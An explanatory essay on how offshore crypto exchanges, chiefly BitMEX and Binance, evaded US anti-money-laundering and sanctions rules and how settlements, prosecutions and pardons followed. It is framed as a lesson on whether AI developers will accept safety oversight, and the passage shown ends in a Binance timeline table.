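# Whether grow-first, comply-later industries eventually accept safety oversight: offshore crypto exchanges and the lesson for AI

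## What exchanges were required to do, and what counts as accepting oversight

A cryptocurrency exchange is a business where customers buy, sell and swap digital currencies such as bitcoin. Several of the largest began in the 2010s as offshore exchanges, which incorporate where rules are light and serve customers in countries where they hold no license. Binance, BitMEX, KuCoin and OKX all took on American customers this way and failed to comply with US law on registration or money laundering. From 2020 onward, US authorities brought cases against one exchange after another. Some settled and let in outside monitors, some left the country, and others collapsed.

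The record of offshore crypto exchanges bears on whether industries that grow first and comply later ever come to accept oversight. The same question arose earlier with online poker and ride-hailing companies. It now arises with developers of the most capable AI models, who also reached an enormous public before there were laws on the safety of their products. The answer depends on what the law required of the exchanges and what counts as accepting oversight.

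### How an exchange works

Customers of a centralized exchange deposit ordinary money or crypto, which the exchange holds for them, and trade with one another through an order book, a running list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices (Hu and Zhang, 2024, *Competition in the Cryptocurrency Exchange Market*). They can withdraw money through a bank or send crypto to a private wallet that the exchange does not control. The exchange collects fees on trades, so its revenue rises and falls with trading volume.

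Some customers, such as market makers, matter far more to an exchange than others. Market makers are trading firms that offer to buy and sell all day, which gives other customers someone to trade with. This makes the market liquid, meaning that a large order can go through without moving the price much.

### The duties that came with American customers

The Bank Secrecy Act is the main US law against money laundering, and the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) enforces it. The act covers money services businesses, which include anyone who transmits money for others. Since 2011, FinCEN's definition of these businesses has included firms "wherever located" that do business "wholly or in substantial part within the United States". A US office is one way to meet this test, but it isn't required.

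FinCEN (2013) applied that definition to crypto in guidance issued in March 2013. The guidance described an exchanger as a business that trades virtual currency for real currency, funds or other virtual currency, and classed exchangers as money transmitters unless a specific exemption applied. The phrase "other virtual currency" matters because Binance offered only crypto-for-crypto trades when it opened four years later. FinCEN issued further guidance on particular crypto business models in May 2019.

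The duties ran on a clock. In FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2023), its settlement with Binance, the bureau worked out the dates for an exchange that launched on July 14, 2017:

- From the first day, Binance had to file suspicious activity reports (SARs), which are confidential reports to FinCEN on suspect transactions. They cover transactions of $2,000 or more where the firm has reason to suspect criminal funds, an attempt to dodge reporting rules, or no lawful purpose. The firm generally has 30 days from detection to file.
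- By October 12, 2017, within 90 days, it needed an anti-money-laundering (AML) program: written policies and controls, a named person in charge, staff training and independent review.
- By January 10, 2018, within 180 days, it had to register with FinCEN as a money services business.

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify who customers are before they trade or withdraw, are part of the AML program. Without them the reporting duty is nearly meaningless, because an exchange can't tell whether a transfer is out of character for a customer it knows only by an email address.

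The definition sets no numerical threshold for "substantial part". In Binance's case, FinCEN pointed to more than a million US users, over 100 US-based staff, a dollar-linked coin offered with a US financial institution, and the purchase of a US wallet company. Those ties are so far past any plausible threshold that the case gives little guidance to a small exchange with a few hundred American customers.

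The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) separately enforces sanctions law, under which Americans may not do business with people in places such as Iran or Cuba. An exchange's matching software pairs offers by price and time, so if Americans and Iranians share an order book, it will sooner or later pair them. *OFAC Issues Compliance Guidance for the Virtual Currency Industry*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that sanctions generally work by strict liability, meaning a firm can be liable without intending a violation, and that they can reach non-US firms. OFAC complained in the guidance that many crypto companies had added sanctions programs only "months, or even years" after opening. Another law firm, Davis Polk (2021), identified the main practical measures OFAC wanted: tools to locate users, blocks on internet addresses from sanctioned places, and analysis to catch people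 who disguise their address.

An exchange could lawfully avoid these American obligations by thoroughly geoblocking American users, which meant refusing them by internet address or identity documents.

### Why delay paid

Identity checks turn customers away. According to the Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*, Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, admitted in his guilty plea that he knew know-your-customer (KYC) rules would lead some customers to go elsewhere. For years Binance opened accounts for anyone with an email address. KuCoin's employees told people on social media that KYC was not mandatory, according to the law firm Fredrikson. An exchange that skips the checks attracts criminals, but also people who value privacy and people who don't want the trouble of photographing a passport.

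Liquidity then compounds the gain. Traders go where trading is already deepest, because their orders fill at better prices there, and each new arrival makes the market deeper. *The Crypto Liquidity Concentration Report*, by the market-data company Kaiko, attributes the concentration of liquidity on a few platforms to "natural market forces". Estimates of this concentration vary widely. FinCEN, citing public reporting, put Binance's share of spot trading (purchases of coins themselves rather than contracts on their price) on centralized exchanges at roughly half in 2021 and about 60% in 2022. Hu and Zhang found that the top two exchanges together handled only about 14% of bitcoin volume in 2022. Their figure covers only one coin, and they think it is probably too low because small exchanges often exaggerate their volume.

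Hu and Zhang's more useful finding is that when a large exchange began to offer a coin, trading in that coin on small exchanges rose, although the standard expectation is that it would fall. Across 256 exchanges, the increase was 38% to 76%, depending on the method. They explain this by saying that small exchanges get liquidity from the large one through arbitrage traders, who buy a coin where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive. They did not test whether an early lead lasts, but rivals that depend on a market leader for liquidity are poorly placed to displace it.

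American customers supplied much of Binance's early lead. The Los Angeles Times' *CEO of world's largest crypto exchange pleads guilty* (2023) cites a 2017 company graphic showing more than 23% of its users in the United States, a larger share than any other country's. By FinCEN's account, one US client made up 12% of all trading on the platform in October 2020. Removing a client that large makes the market worse for everyone who stays. In a September 2019 chat, which Garland, then attorney general, read out in the Department of Justice's *Attorney General Merrick B. Garland Delivers Remarks*, Zhao said that Binance would not have grown so big if it had blocked Americans from the start, and that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission".

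That is one man's guess about what might have happened, though he made it in private and was well placed to know. The closest comparison is Binance.US, the separate exchange that opened for Americans in September 2019 and registered with FinCEN that December. It offered fewer coins and no derivatives (contracts on a coin's price), and it handled much less volume. It also started two years after Binance, so compliance alone cannot explain its smaller size.

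### Regulatory entrepreneurship

Pollman and Barry (2017) call this kind of bet "regulatory entrepreneurship", their term for a venture "in which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan". Their examples include Uber, Airbnb and Tesla. An earlier draft (Barry and Pollman, 2016) describes three new tactics that such companies use. They start in a legal gray area, or plainly break the law, and ask forgiveness later. They try to grow "too big to ban" before regulators can act, and they turn their customers into a lobby. A company can also get what it wants without a change to the statute if the authorities credibly stop enforcing it.

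Offshore exchanges fit the first two tactics well. Zhao's line about forgiveness is close to a maxim Barry and Pollman had written down three years earlier. The third tactic, rallying users, fits badly. When New York's mayor moved against Uber in 2015, the company used its app to mobilize riders and drivers, who sent city hall more than 20,000 emails in five days. Binance, by contrast, hid its American customers. In October 2020, according to FinCEN, Zhao told an employee to warn a US trading firm not to connect from a US address, and added, "Don't leave anything in writing." Pollman and Barry also thought the strategy worked best against state and local laws, when the fight was in politics rather than in court, whereas the exchanges faced federal criminal law.

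The concealment weakens the case for sympathy with this strategy. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024), an article in a University of Chicago law journal, takes a more favorable view of rule-breaking companies and describes them as offering "overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback and dynamism". But a city can only learn from breaches it can see, as when thousands of residents openly ignore a taxi rule.

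### The complaint about regulation by lawsuit

The industry's defense is that US regulators never told it the rules. It says agencies sued first and left everyone else to work out the law from the settlements, a practice critics call regulation by enforcement. The complaint has considerable merit. Both the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices stocks and other investments, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which polices commodity derivatives, claimed authority over crypto. The CFTC declared bitcoin a commodity in a 2015 settlement with the firm Coinflip, and Fredrikson notes that the industry got no rulemaking or "real guidance" with it. Coinbase, the largest US exchange, asked the SEC in July 2022 to write rules for digital assets. The SEC sued Coinbase for failing to register in June 2023 and rejected the request that December. In January 2025 a federal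 appeals court ruled that the SEC had not adequately explained the rejection. Exchanges also argued that SEC registration, which Congress designed for stock exchanges that deal with brokers, did not accommodate platforms that serve the public directly and hold customers' assets.

But this dispute was about securities and commodities law. FinCEN had spelled out the separate anti-money-laundering duties early. It issued its 2013 guidance in response to questions from financial institutions and others, and the accompanying press release gave the aim as "clarity and regulatory certainty" (FinCEN 2013). FinCEN said it was interpreting only its own rules, so the guidance could not settle whether a coin was a security, but a business that accepts and transmits value is a money transmitter either way. Registration was also workable, because it means filing a form without waiting for approval, and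 the company behind Binance.US did it within months of opening. There was also little doubt that FinCEN would pursue foreign firms, since within two weeks of Binance's launch it penalized BTC-e, a foreign exchange, for the same kind of failures.

According to Garland, Binance's senior managers understood that they had to register and run an AML program. The guilty pleas by Binance and KuCoin rested on money-transmission, AML or sanctions law, and none depended on whether a token was a security. The objection that the law was unclear has more force where agencies added other charges, as the CFTC did in 2020 when it accused BitMEX of running an unregistered trading platform as well as breaking AML rules. It also has some force for small exchanges near the edge of the "substantial part" test, but it does not excuse a platform that had a million American users and filed no SARs.

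### Four outcomes

Every exchange that settles announces a fresh start, so the later cases need a stricter vocabulary than "complied" or "did not".

Paper compliance means rules and announcements that satisfy a regulator on their face but do not change what the firm does. For example, Binance said in 2019 that it would block Americans, but until January 2021 visitors with US internet addresses could keep trading by certifying that they were not US persons. OFAC (2023) wrote that Binance had taken steps "to project an image of compliance", and the National Law Review used the term "paper compliance" in its headline, *Binance’s Paper Compliance Program Crumples Under OFAC Scrutiny*.

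Market exit means ending service in a country instead of meeting its rules. KuCoin agreed to leave the United States for two years, and FinCEN required Binance to leave completely. Even a genuine exit may reveal little about a firm's attitude to oversight, because leaving one country doesn't require it to check customers in others. Exits also need proof, since Binance falsely announced one in 2019.

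Working controls stop or report prohibited activity in practice, even when this costs revenue. The lost revenue makes the test hard to fake, because any exchange will close the account of a customer it can spare. For years Binance kept a US-owned trading firm that was among its ten largest spot market makers, even though it had evidence of the firm's ownership on file. It removed the firm only as part of its 2023 settlement with FinCEN. That removal is the sort of evidence to look for, though Binance made it under compulsion.

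Lasting compliance means working controls that remain after enforcement pressure eases, so it takes the longest of the outcomes to observe. Binance accepted a monitorship, in which an outside expert, paid by the company but reporting to the government, checks that the company keeps its promises. The Justice Department set a term of three years and FinCEN five. One would expect any firm that still fears prosecutors to behave well during those years, so the most informative evidence comes after the monitor leaves or the political climate changes. Little of this evidence exists, partly because suspicious activity reports are confidential and outsiders seldom see controls at work.

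The climate did turn. The main US actions against the exchanges, in date order, run into presidential pardons:

| Date | Exchange | Action |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | BTC-e | FinCEN penalizes the exchange; prosecutors indict it and an alleged operator |
| October 2020 | BitMEX | CFTC sues; prosecutors charge the founders |
| August 2021 | BitMEX | Company settles with the CFTC and FinCEN |
| April 2022 | Garantex | OFAC sanctions the exchange, which operated mainly from Russia |
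| November 2023 | FTX | Jury convicts founder Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud |
| November 2023 | Binance | Company and Zhao plead guilty; Zhao resigns |
| July 2024 | BitMEX | Company pleads guilty to a Bank Secrecy Act violation |
| January 2025 | KuCoin | Company pleads guilty and agrees to leave the US market for two years |
| February 2025 | OKX | Company pleads guilty to unlicensed money transmission |
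| March 2025 | Garantex | US and European authorities seize its web domains and servers |
| March 2025 | BitMEX | President Trump pardons the founders |
| October 2025 | Binance | President Trump pardons Zhao |

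## BitMEX and the prosecution of its founders

BitMEX went through nearly every stage of American enforcement: an investigation, civil and criminal charges, a settlement, guilty pleas by its founders and then by the company, and a fine. Presidential pardons followed. The exchange stayed open throughout, so researchers can compare its behavior before and after each step.

### An email address was enough

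Arthur Hayes, Ben Delo and Samuel Reed launched BitMEX in 2014 through a Seychelles company, HDR Global Trading, named after their initials. BitMEX sold highly leveraged derivatives on bitcoin and other coins, which let customers take positions many times larger than the money they put down. Much of the public record of how the founders ran it comes from *United States v. Arthur Hayes* (2022), a memo in which prosecutors argued that Hayes should go to prison. The memo gives only the prosecution's side, but it relies heavily on the founders' own messages, and Hayes had already pleaded guilty.

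According to the memo, the founders chose the Seychelles because the country "had no clarity on Bitcoin". They dealt with customers only in bitcoin because they believed in 2014 that no money-laundering rule covered such trades. Shortly before live trading opened that November, Hayes told Delo what BitMEX would ask of new customers: "Basically just valid email address until we feel significant pressure to do otherwise."

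The legal theory lasted less than a year. US law treats a firm that takes orders for futures and holds customers' deposits as a futures commission merchant, which must register with the CFTC and run an anti-money-laundering program. When the CFTC classified bitcoin as a commodity in September 2015, Hayes read the agency's orders. He later acknowledged to the court that he had concluded BitMEX might have to check customers' identities if it served Americans.

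The founders could lawfully have avoided this by excluding Americans, and they claimed to do so. BitMEX's terms barred US customers, and its sign-up page refused US internet addresses. But BitMEX checked addresses only when a customer opened an account, so an American could sign up through a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location, and then log in normally. BitMEX also kept the US customers it already had, and people whose accounts it closed could open new ones with the same email address. In July 2017, nearly two years into the ban, an internal report still ranked the United States first among countries by visits and average daily users.

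Hayes said he had assumed the American addresses belonged to Chinese customers using VPNs, and that he did not think blocking VPNs was technically possible. The U.S. government replied that the same reports listed China separately and that Netflix was already taking measures against VPN users. Hayes also said that compliance had been "not practicable" for a company with few resources at the start. That may have been true in 2015, but by January 2018 BitMEX was taking in more than $20 million a month, and it did not require identity checks for all users until almost three years later.

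An episode from May 2018 shows how the missing controls affected victims of crime. A German lawyer wrote that a client's stolen bitcoin might have passed through BitMEX, and the exchange froze the suspect account. Hayes told the lawyer to get a Seychelles court order. When none arrived after a few weeks, he had the account unfrozen, and its user withdrew what a BitMEX employee had called "the stolen bitcoin". BitMEX filed no suspicious activity reports with FinCEN between its launch and the indictment.

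### What prompted the identity checks

Hayes argued before his sentencing that BitMEX had begun planning identity checks voluntarily, in May 2019. The dates count against him:

| Date | Investigation and charges | Identity checks at BitMEX |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | | Live trading opens to anyone with an email address |
| November 2018 | CFTC's investigation comes into the open | None |
| May 2019 | CFTC has already subpoenaed the company and questioned employees | Planning begins, by Hayes's account |
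| August 2020 | | BitMEX announces mandatory checks, with a deadline in February 2021, and introduces them on August 28 |
| October 1, 2020 | CFTC sues; prosecutors unseal charges against the founders | |
| November 5, 2020 | | Unverified customers can no longer open positions |
| December 4, 2020 | | Unverified customers can no longer withdraw money |

The CFTC had questioned Reed and other employees specifically about identity checks before the planning started, and the company's own accounts don't date the work any earlier. Ben Radclyffe, the commercial director of BitMEX's parent company, told CoinDesk (2020) in October 2020 that it had taken "over a year". Alexander Höptner, the chief executive in 2021, dated the technical work to late 2019. Prosecutors thought BitMEX did essentially nothing for more than a year after May 2019, but the two sides may disagree about what counts as a step.

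After the indictment, BitMEX (2020) brought its February deadline forward by three months, explaining that "recent events" had underscored the need for robust checks. It also said that verified customers already accounted for more than half of its trading volume, so the August announcement had some effect before any deadline arrived. It therefore seems likely that BitMEX decided to verify customers because of the investigation and moved the deadline because of the indictment. It is impossible to know whether BitMEX would have kept to February without the indictment, though it had waited 21 months after learning of an open investigation before announcing anything.

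From December 2020, BitMEX required every customer to upload a photo ID and proof of address before depositing, trading or withdrawing. In *What We've Learned*, Höptner (2021) admitted that "we lost users and volume", and complained that other exchanges still let people trade after completing only some of the steps or none. His admission of losses is more believable because he had an interest in presenting the change as a success. Judged by lost revenue, the identity checks worked, but outsiders could not see whether BitMEX then reported the suspicious customers it found.

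### Where the business went

BitMEX was already in decline when the charges were filed. CF Benchmarks' *Why Crypto shrugs off BitMEX’s Disintegration* tracked open interest in bitcoin futures, meaning the value of all outstanding contracts. In early September 2019, BitMEX held $1.3 billion of the $2.6 billion total, or half. On September 30, 2020, the day before the charges, it held $732 million of $3.7 billion, or about a fifth.

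BitMEX's decline accelerated when the bitcoin price crashed on March 12, 2020. By April, according to The Block's *BitMEX cedes bitcoin futures market dominance* (2020), Binance, OKEx (now OKX) and Huobi each handled more bitcoin futures trading per day than BitMEX. One trader attributed this to shrinking liquidity and users moving elsewhere. When users leave an exchange, its liquidity falls, which gives others a reason to leave and reverses the effect that helped it grow.

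The charges then prompted customers to withdraw more than 41,000 bitcoin in roughly a day. CoinDesk reported that 4,786 went to Binance, 3,899 to Gemini and 989 to Kraken. Gemini is an American exchange known for strict identity checks, so some customers may have wanted to keep their money somewhere safer, though others were perhaps just selling. Bitcoin held at BitMEX fell from 192,986 to 135,619 within days, and to 117,510 by mid-January 2021. The Block's *BitMEX's bitcoin balance has dropped more than 60% since March 2020* (2021) put the January balance more than 62% below its March 2020 level. By those figures, about three-fifths of the loss came before the charges.

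Neither the prosecution nor the identity checks can explain most of BitMEX's fall, although both probably made recovery harder. Radclyffe pointed to rising sign-ups after the checks began, but a rally in crypto prices was lifting sign-ups across the industry.

A later CoinDesk ranking of bitcoin futures exchanges put Binance first, followed by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, Bybit, OKEx and Deribit, with BitMEX outside the top five. The Chicago exchange, a regulated American venue, had been fifth at the start of that week and rose because a price crash wiped out positions at its offshore rivals. When the CFTC announced the BitMEX case, its chairman, Heath Tarbert, said lawbreakers must not gain an advantage over exchanges that follow the rules. Much of the advantage had passed to Binance and OKEx, which were also breaking American law and would later plead guilty.

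### The settlement and the founders' sentences

BitMEX settled with the CFTC and FinCEN in August 2021 for $100 million, without admitting or denying FinCEN's findings. FinCEN found at least $209 million in transactions with darknet markets or mixing services, which obscure where coins came from. It also found that BitMEX had failed to report 588 suspicious transactions, and that senior managers had sometimes altered customer records to hide that a customer was American.

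BitMEX had to pay $80 million at once. The agencies suspended the other $20 million on condition that it hired independent consultants to search old transactions for activity it should have reported, and to carry out two reviews of whether its controls kept it from operating in the United States to any substantial extent. The settlement did not require a monitor to oversee the business as a whole.

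The three founders pleaded guilty in 2022 to violating the Bank Secrecy Act, and each agreed to pay $10 million. The suggested sentence under federal guidelines was six to twelve months in prison. The court's Probation Office recommended no prison and called the crime "a technical violation of banking law", committed while the rules for crypto were still new.

Prosecutors wanted a sentence of more than twelve months for Hayes. They argued that the guidelines for this offense don't take its scale into account, so he faced the same range as someone running a small check-cashing shop with a bad anti-money-laundering program. People who had run smaller unlicensed crypto businesses had received between one and five years. The prosecutors' best argument was that the $10 million fine roughly matched what Hayes had gained directly from the offense, while he had received some $150 million in dividends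 over the five years. If founders who are caught give up only their direct gain, and many are never caught, breaking the law remains profitable on average.

Judge John Koeltl sent none of them to prison. Hayes got six months of home detention and two years of probation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Lee reported from court in *BitMEX Hayes Got 6 Months at Home as Delo Back to HK* that Delo got thirty months of probation, Reed got eighteen months, and Gregory Dwyer, BitMEX's first employee and later its head of business development, got one year and a $150,000 fine. At Delo's sentencing, the judge said the government had chosen not to pursue money laundering or fraud.

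### The fine on the company

The company pleaded guilty to the same offense in July 2024, nearly three years after its civil settlement. Lee reported that in October 2024 Koeltl said the arguments had become too personal and noted the defense's claim that prosecutors were pursuing the company because they thought his sentences for the individuals were too low.

Prosecutors asked the court to fine BitMEX $417 million. According to FX News Group's *US Govt asks Court to impose $417M fine on BitMEX*, they started from at least $155 million in revenue from American sources between September 2015 and September 2020, which they treated as the company's gain. BitMEX replied that it had already paid enough and had become a "compliant business".

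On January 15, 2025, Koeltl fined the company $100 million and put it on probation for two years. According to Baker McKenzie's *BitMEX Fined Additional $100 Million for Flouting U.S. Anti-Money Laundering Laws* (2025), he accepted a government expert's evidence that BitMEX took in over $1.3 billion during the violations and that roughly 11% of its users were in the United States. He also observed that the company had for five years denied being in the country and accepted responsibility only after the indictment.

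The fine was still far below the guidelines range of $231 million to $471 million. McDermott Will & Schulte's *The High Cost of Noncompliance* (2025) explains that Koeltl thought a penalty near the top would be too severe given the $130 million already imposed on the company and its founders. The fine and those earlier penalties total $230 million, almost exactly the bottom of the range. BitMEX's *Our Statement On Recent News* presented the result as a vindication. The company said prosecutors had first demanded more than $200 million for a plea deal, which it refused as "ridiculous".

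### The message inside Binance

Prosecutors had told the court that the whole industry was watching BitMEX, and Binance, at least, was. In October 2020, the month of the charges, a Binance employee asked the chief compliance officer to exempt a large American trading firm from the rules on US ties and from supplying its main owner's passport. The firm was the market maker that Binance kept until its 2023 settlement. The officer replied, according to FinCEN's order against Binance, that "the Bitmex incident has made management more cautious of U.S. nexus" (ties to the US). He told the employee to check whether the business team still wanted to go ahead, adding, "If they still want to, I will exceptionally approve." He approved the request the same day.

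Binance's management evidently knew about the charges within weeks, and they made an exemption slightly harder to get, but they did not outweigh the value of a top client. The deterrent may have been weaker at that point because nobody at BitMEX had been sentenced, but Binance also kept the client through BitMEX's $100 million settlement and its founders' convictions. In late 2021, Binance moved the firm's fee discounts to a new British Virgin Islands entity with the same American owners.

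One exchange of messages about one client is weak evidence about a company of Binance's size. The timing of two other changes is consistent with a modest deterrent effect. Binance closed its self-certification loophole for American visitors in January 2021, three months after the BitMEX charges. In August 2021, the month BitMEX settled, Binance said it was cutting off automated trading for many US firms, though it spared the most lucrative ones. FinCEN attributed neither change to the BitMEX case, and US authorities had been questioning Binance since 2018. If the case did play a part, it made Binance stricter with its less lucrative customers and more secretive about the rest.

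### The pardons

In March 2025 President Trump pardoned HDR Global Trading, its three founders and Dwyer. Scholars interviewed for The Intercept's *Trump Just Pardoned … a Corporation?* knew of no earlier full pardon of a company, though they thought it was within his powers. The pardon came hours before the deadline for BitMEX's $100 million fine, which the company had not yet paid. If it had paid, it could not have got the money back, because under an 1877 Supreme Court precedent a pardon cannot recover money already in the Treasury.

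The defendants had long maintained that the prosecution was unfair. Hayes's lawyers called it the first of its kind. The company argued that its conduct began in a period of regulatory uncertainty, that it had fixed its failings, and that prosecutors were wasting public money on an "old news" charge. The point about timing has some merit, since BitMEX had been checking every customer for four years when the court fined it. The claim of uncertainty is weaker, given what Hayes admitted he understood in September 2015. A company that fixes its controls only after investigators arrive also keeps the revenue it earned without them.

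Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Intercept that, after the pardon, a company in a favored industry could be caught, prosecuted and fined $100 million, "and it doesn't matter". He expected other companies to lobby for the same treatment. Frank Bowman, a law professor at the University of Missouri, objected to a series of pardons granted to corporate offenders without serious regard to the merits, though the idea of pardoning a corporation did not trouble him.

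The sums support the critics. Excluding the 2025 fine, the company and its founders faced at most $130 million in penalties. *BitMEX Fined $100M For 5 Years Of Flouting US Banking Law* (Brush, 2025) puts that total at $110 million, and the difference matches the suspended $20 million. Both are below the $155 million that prosecutors said BitMEX earned from Americans. That figure is revenue, not profit, and Hayes's lawyers said the company had also spent tens of millions on remediation and compliance. Even so, the totals would give a rival little reason to think that BitMEX had lost money by serving Americans illegally.

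The pardon also ended the company's two-year probation after about ten weeks. Any checks BitMEX has kept since then are therefore better evidence of lasting compliance than those it ran while a sentence was pending. The company told The Intercept that it still bars US citizens, a claim it also made in 2015.

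## Binance to 2023, from evasion to a $4.3 billion plea

Binance took over much of the futures trading that BitMEX lost. Changpeng Zhao had launched it in July 2017, and by March 2018 it was the world's largest crypto exchange, with almost 8 million users, according to OFAC. BitMEX had relied on little more than its terms of service and a check at sign-up to keep Americans out. To appear compliant, Binance hired a chief compliance officer, wrote policies, announced a ban on Americans and opened a separate exchange for them, but it kept the American customers who brought in the most money.

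Most of the evidence comes from the November 2023 settlements, in which US agencies quoted Binance's internal messages at length. Binance admitted the facts in its plea agreement with the Justice Department but neither admitted nor denied FinCEN's additional findings. Although no court tested those findings, Binance's managers wrote so plainly about what they were doing that the main points are hard to dispute.

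### A compliance program on paper

By spring 2020 Binance nominally had all four parts of the anti-money-laundering program that US law required, but FinCEN found each of them inadequate.

Binance wrote its first compliance policy in July 2018, nine months after the legal deadline. The policy barred dealings with unlicensed casinos, yet Binance exchanged more than $1 billion with gambling sites. The compliance officer, who started in April 2018, had almost no experience running a compliance program. Binance began training only selected employees in June 2019. The first independent review, in March 2020, covered 31 accounts, tested no transactions and left out every customer who had not passed KYC checks.

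At that time, most Binance customers had not passed identity checks. Someone who had given only an email address could withdraw just under two bitcoin a day, at times worth more than $130,000. In August 2018 an outside firm warned Binance that one of the worst hacking groups it had seen appeared to be cashing out stolen coins there. Binance received another warning in March 2019 that nobody could screen customers against sanctions lists without at least their names.

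The paperwork was commercially useful because banks ask to see it. In June 2018, the compliance officer told a financial institution that Binance blocked internet addresses from sanctioned countries. OFAC found that two months later he told a colleague that Binance still supported Iranian customers but that this "has to be done non-openly". In September, his deputy wrote that Zhao "keeps saying that compliance is here to make Binance APPEAR compliant".

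### The 2019 ban on Americans

For its first two years, Binance did nothing to keep Americans off its platform. In June 2019 it announced that it would block them and open Binance.US for them instead. A month earlier, while managers were discussing the block, Zhao had asked for a notice that would let Americans know how to get around it "without explicitly stating it", and offered to check the wording himself.

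The block that followed let users in if they certified that they were not American, and FinCEN found that Binance accepted their word even when it held information to the contrary. In August 2019 Binance had to explain its controls to a state regulator that oversaw one of its partner companies. It falsely claimed that it blocked users it determined to be in the United States and that staff checked by hand for Americans who disguised their location.

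More than a year after the announcement, an internal monthly report at Binance put 16% of registered users in the United States, more than in any other country, Attorney General Garland said in his Department of Justice remarks. The next report replaced the American label with "UNKWN", which held about the same share of users. A senior manager had ordered the change and limited who inside the company could see the data. The relabeling suggests that Binance had not simply overlooked its American customers.

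Binance.US is harder to judge. In the fall of 2018 senior managers received two presentations, called "Tai Chi" inside the company, that proposed a US business to draw regulators' attention and pay small fines while the main exchange carried on. The managers rejected the idea in a message to the author, which is the best evidence in Binance's favor, but FinCEN thought they adopted much of it anyway. After the launch, the compliance officer wrote to the chief financial officer that regulators who wanted to punish the main exchange for its past could now reach it through the US company. The chief financial officer answered that this was "one of the purposes" of having it.

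Binance.US registered with FinCEN, so it was more than a facade. But Zhao and another person tied to the main exchange held two of its three board seats, and it ran on the main exchange's matching software. For much of the period, Binance.US staff had to rely on Binance employees in China to get some of its own data, even to answer American regulators.

In October 2019 the same compliance officer wrote that "a clean block" of Americans on the main exchange would minimize the sanctions risk, and that persuading Zhao to accept one was a priority. Binance did not begin to block US internet addresses until April 2021, according to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement*.

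### The customers Binance wanted to keep

Binance gave its largest traders VIP status, with lower fees and higher limits. In 2019 they generated two-thirds to three-quarters of both trading volume and revenue. American VIPs at times paid 15% to 20% of all transaction fees. Binance therefore stood to lose much less revenue by blocking ordinary Americans than by blocking the large American trading firms, and it was stricter with the ordinary users.

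FinCEN found that in the summer of 2019, senior managers held several meetings on how to keep these clients despite the ban. They began with the 22 most active. Zhao described the goal as "reduc[ing] the losses to ourselves" while keeping American regulators from causing trouble. If a client's file already showed American ties, employees privately asked for new documents in the name of an offshore company. If only an internet address linked the client to the United States, they encouraged the client to disguise it. One manager assured Zhao that the work would leave no record in the company's system, and some employees used false names with customers.

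In the September 2019 chat where he said it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission", Zhao also pointed to the two years of US revenue that Binance would have lost by blocking Americans. He described the situation as a "grey zone", the Los Angeles Times reported. That phrase is difficult to read as honest uncertainty about the law, given the file changes his staff were making that summer and a December 2020 message in which an employee explained that the top 100 users would face no restrictions because Zhao wanted them to have time to find "new non-US entities".

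Americans could also reach Binance through brokers. Binance let some brokers run an unlimited number of sub-accounts for their own clients, and until the end of 2021 it did not require them to confirm that they checked those clients. One American trading firm changed its registration with Binance three times and then returned through a broker's sub-account. Binance still had roughly 100 such brokers in November 2022, and FinCEN examined about half of them. Of those examined, six were US firms, 16 showed clear signs of serving Americans, and 22 appeared to place no restrictions on American clients.

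### Customer A

FinCEN's most detailed example is a market maker that Binance exempted from its rules the same month BitMEX was charged. Customer A, as FinCEN called it, was the crypto subsidiary of a well-known American trading firm. It opened its account in January 2018 with an application that listed "USA" as its country and included an employee's US passport and a chart naming an American citizen as majority owner. Zhao was among those who received these documents by email.

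In the summer of 2019, as the ban approached, the firm opened an account for a Cayman Islands subsidiary, which took over the trading. In September 2020 the KYC team asked for the Cayman company's registration papers, although Binance's records had identified the client as American for more than two years. After the exemption that October, Binance granted the client several extensions, and employees explained the delay by saying Customer A was "a big client".

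In late 2021, an American-owned company in the British Virgin Islands took over the client's fee discounts. It also depended on the United States. American staff worked on its trading methods, and part of its profits went to an affiliate of its US parent every month. Binance's own written procedures should have excluded the company, because they barred any company in which people from restricted countries held half or more of the shares.

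Trading firms commonly use offshore subsidiaries, and having one is not in itself evasion, so the arrangement looked respectable. Anyone who checked the file would have found a genuine foreign company with genuine papers. Binance's records changed several times in four years, while the owners and much of the operation stayed American. FinCEN found that in 2022 Binance stopped relying mainly on ownership to identify US customers, because continuing to do so would have meant removing important VIPs. It removed some firms under the new definition, but not Customer A.

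Zhao also had a personal interest in Customer A, because his wholly owned company, Merit Peak, traded about $1.2 billion with it between April 2019 and September 2021. Merit Peak handled large orders that did not suit Binance's public order book.

### What went through the exchange

Binance had more than 1 million US users but filed no suspicious activity reports. FinCEN identified well over 100,000 suspicious transactions that the exchange should have reported, involving ransomware gangs, terrorist groups and sites selling child abuse material. Binance's compliance officer told colleagues that senior management did not want any reports filed.

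From 2019, Binance also had a procedure for warning VIPs about police inquiries. Employees could not tell a client to run, but could give "a strong hint". In July 2020, after a client had received money from Hydra, a Russian online drug market, staff closed his account as "tainted" and told him he could open a new one.

Binance did help police in some cases, including Israeli seizures of money linked to Hamas, as FinCEN acknowledged. But help on request is a poor substitute for reporting suspicious activity, because investigators must already know whom to ask about. Until at least August 2021, Binance also wanted American officers to sign a promise to cover its legal costs before it would hand over information.

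Binance earned little from its sanctions violations, despite their large value. Prosecutors counted $898 million in trades between US users and users in Iran from January 2018 to May 2022. Over a slightly longer period, OFAC counted $599.5 million for Iran and $706 million for all sanctioned places and people. The agencies evidently identified Iranian users differently. OFAC estimated that these trades made up less than 0.0028% of Binance's volume and earned it operating income in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Binance could easily have given up that income, but blocking the trades effectively would have required it to know who its customers were.

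### When the real controls arrived

| Date | Change at Binance | Pressure from US authorities |
|---|---|---|
| April to July 2018 | First compliance officer and written AML policy | A US authority has already made contact; Binance denies operating in its jurisdiction |
| Summer 2019 | Self-certification for visitors with US addresses | State regulator asks about the controls |
| January to April 2021 | Self-certification ends and address blocking begins | BitMEX has faced charges since October 2020 |
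| August 2021 | KYC required for new accounts; many US firms lose automated access | BitMEX settles |
| May 2022 | Existing customers can no longer trade without KYC | |
| March 2023 | | CFTC sues Binance, Zhao and the former compliance officer |
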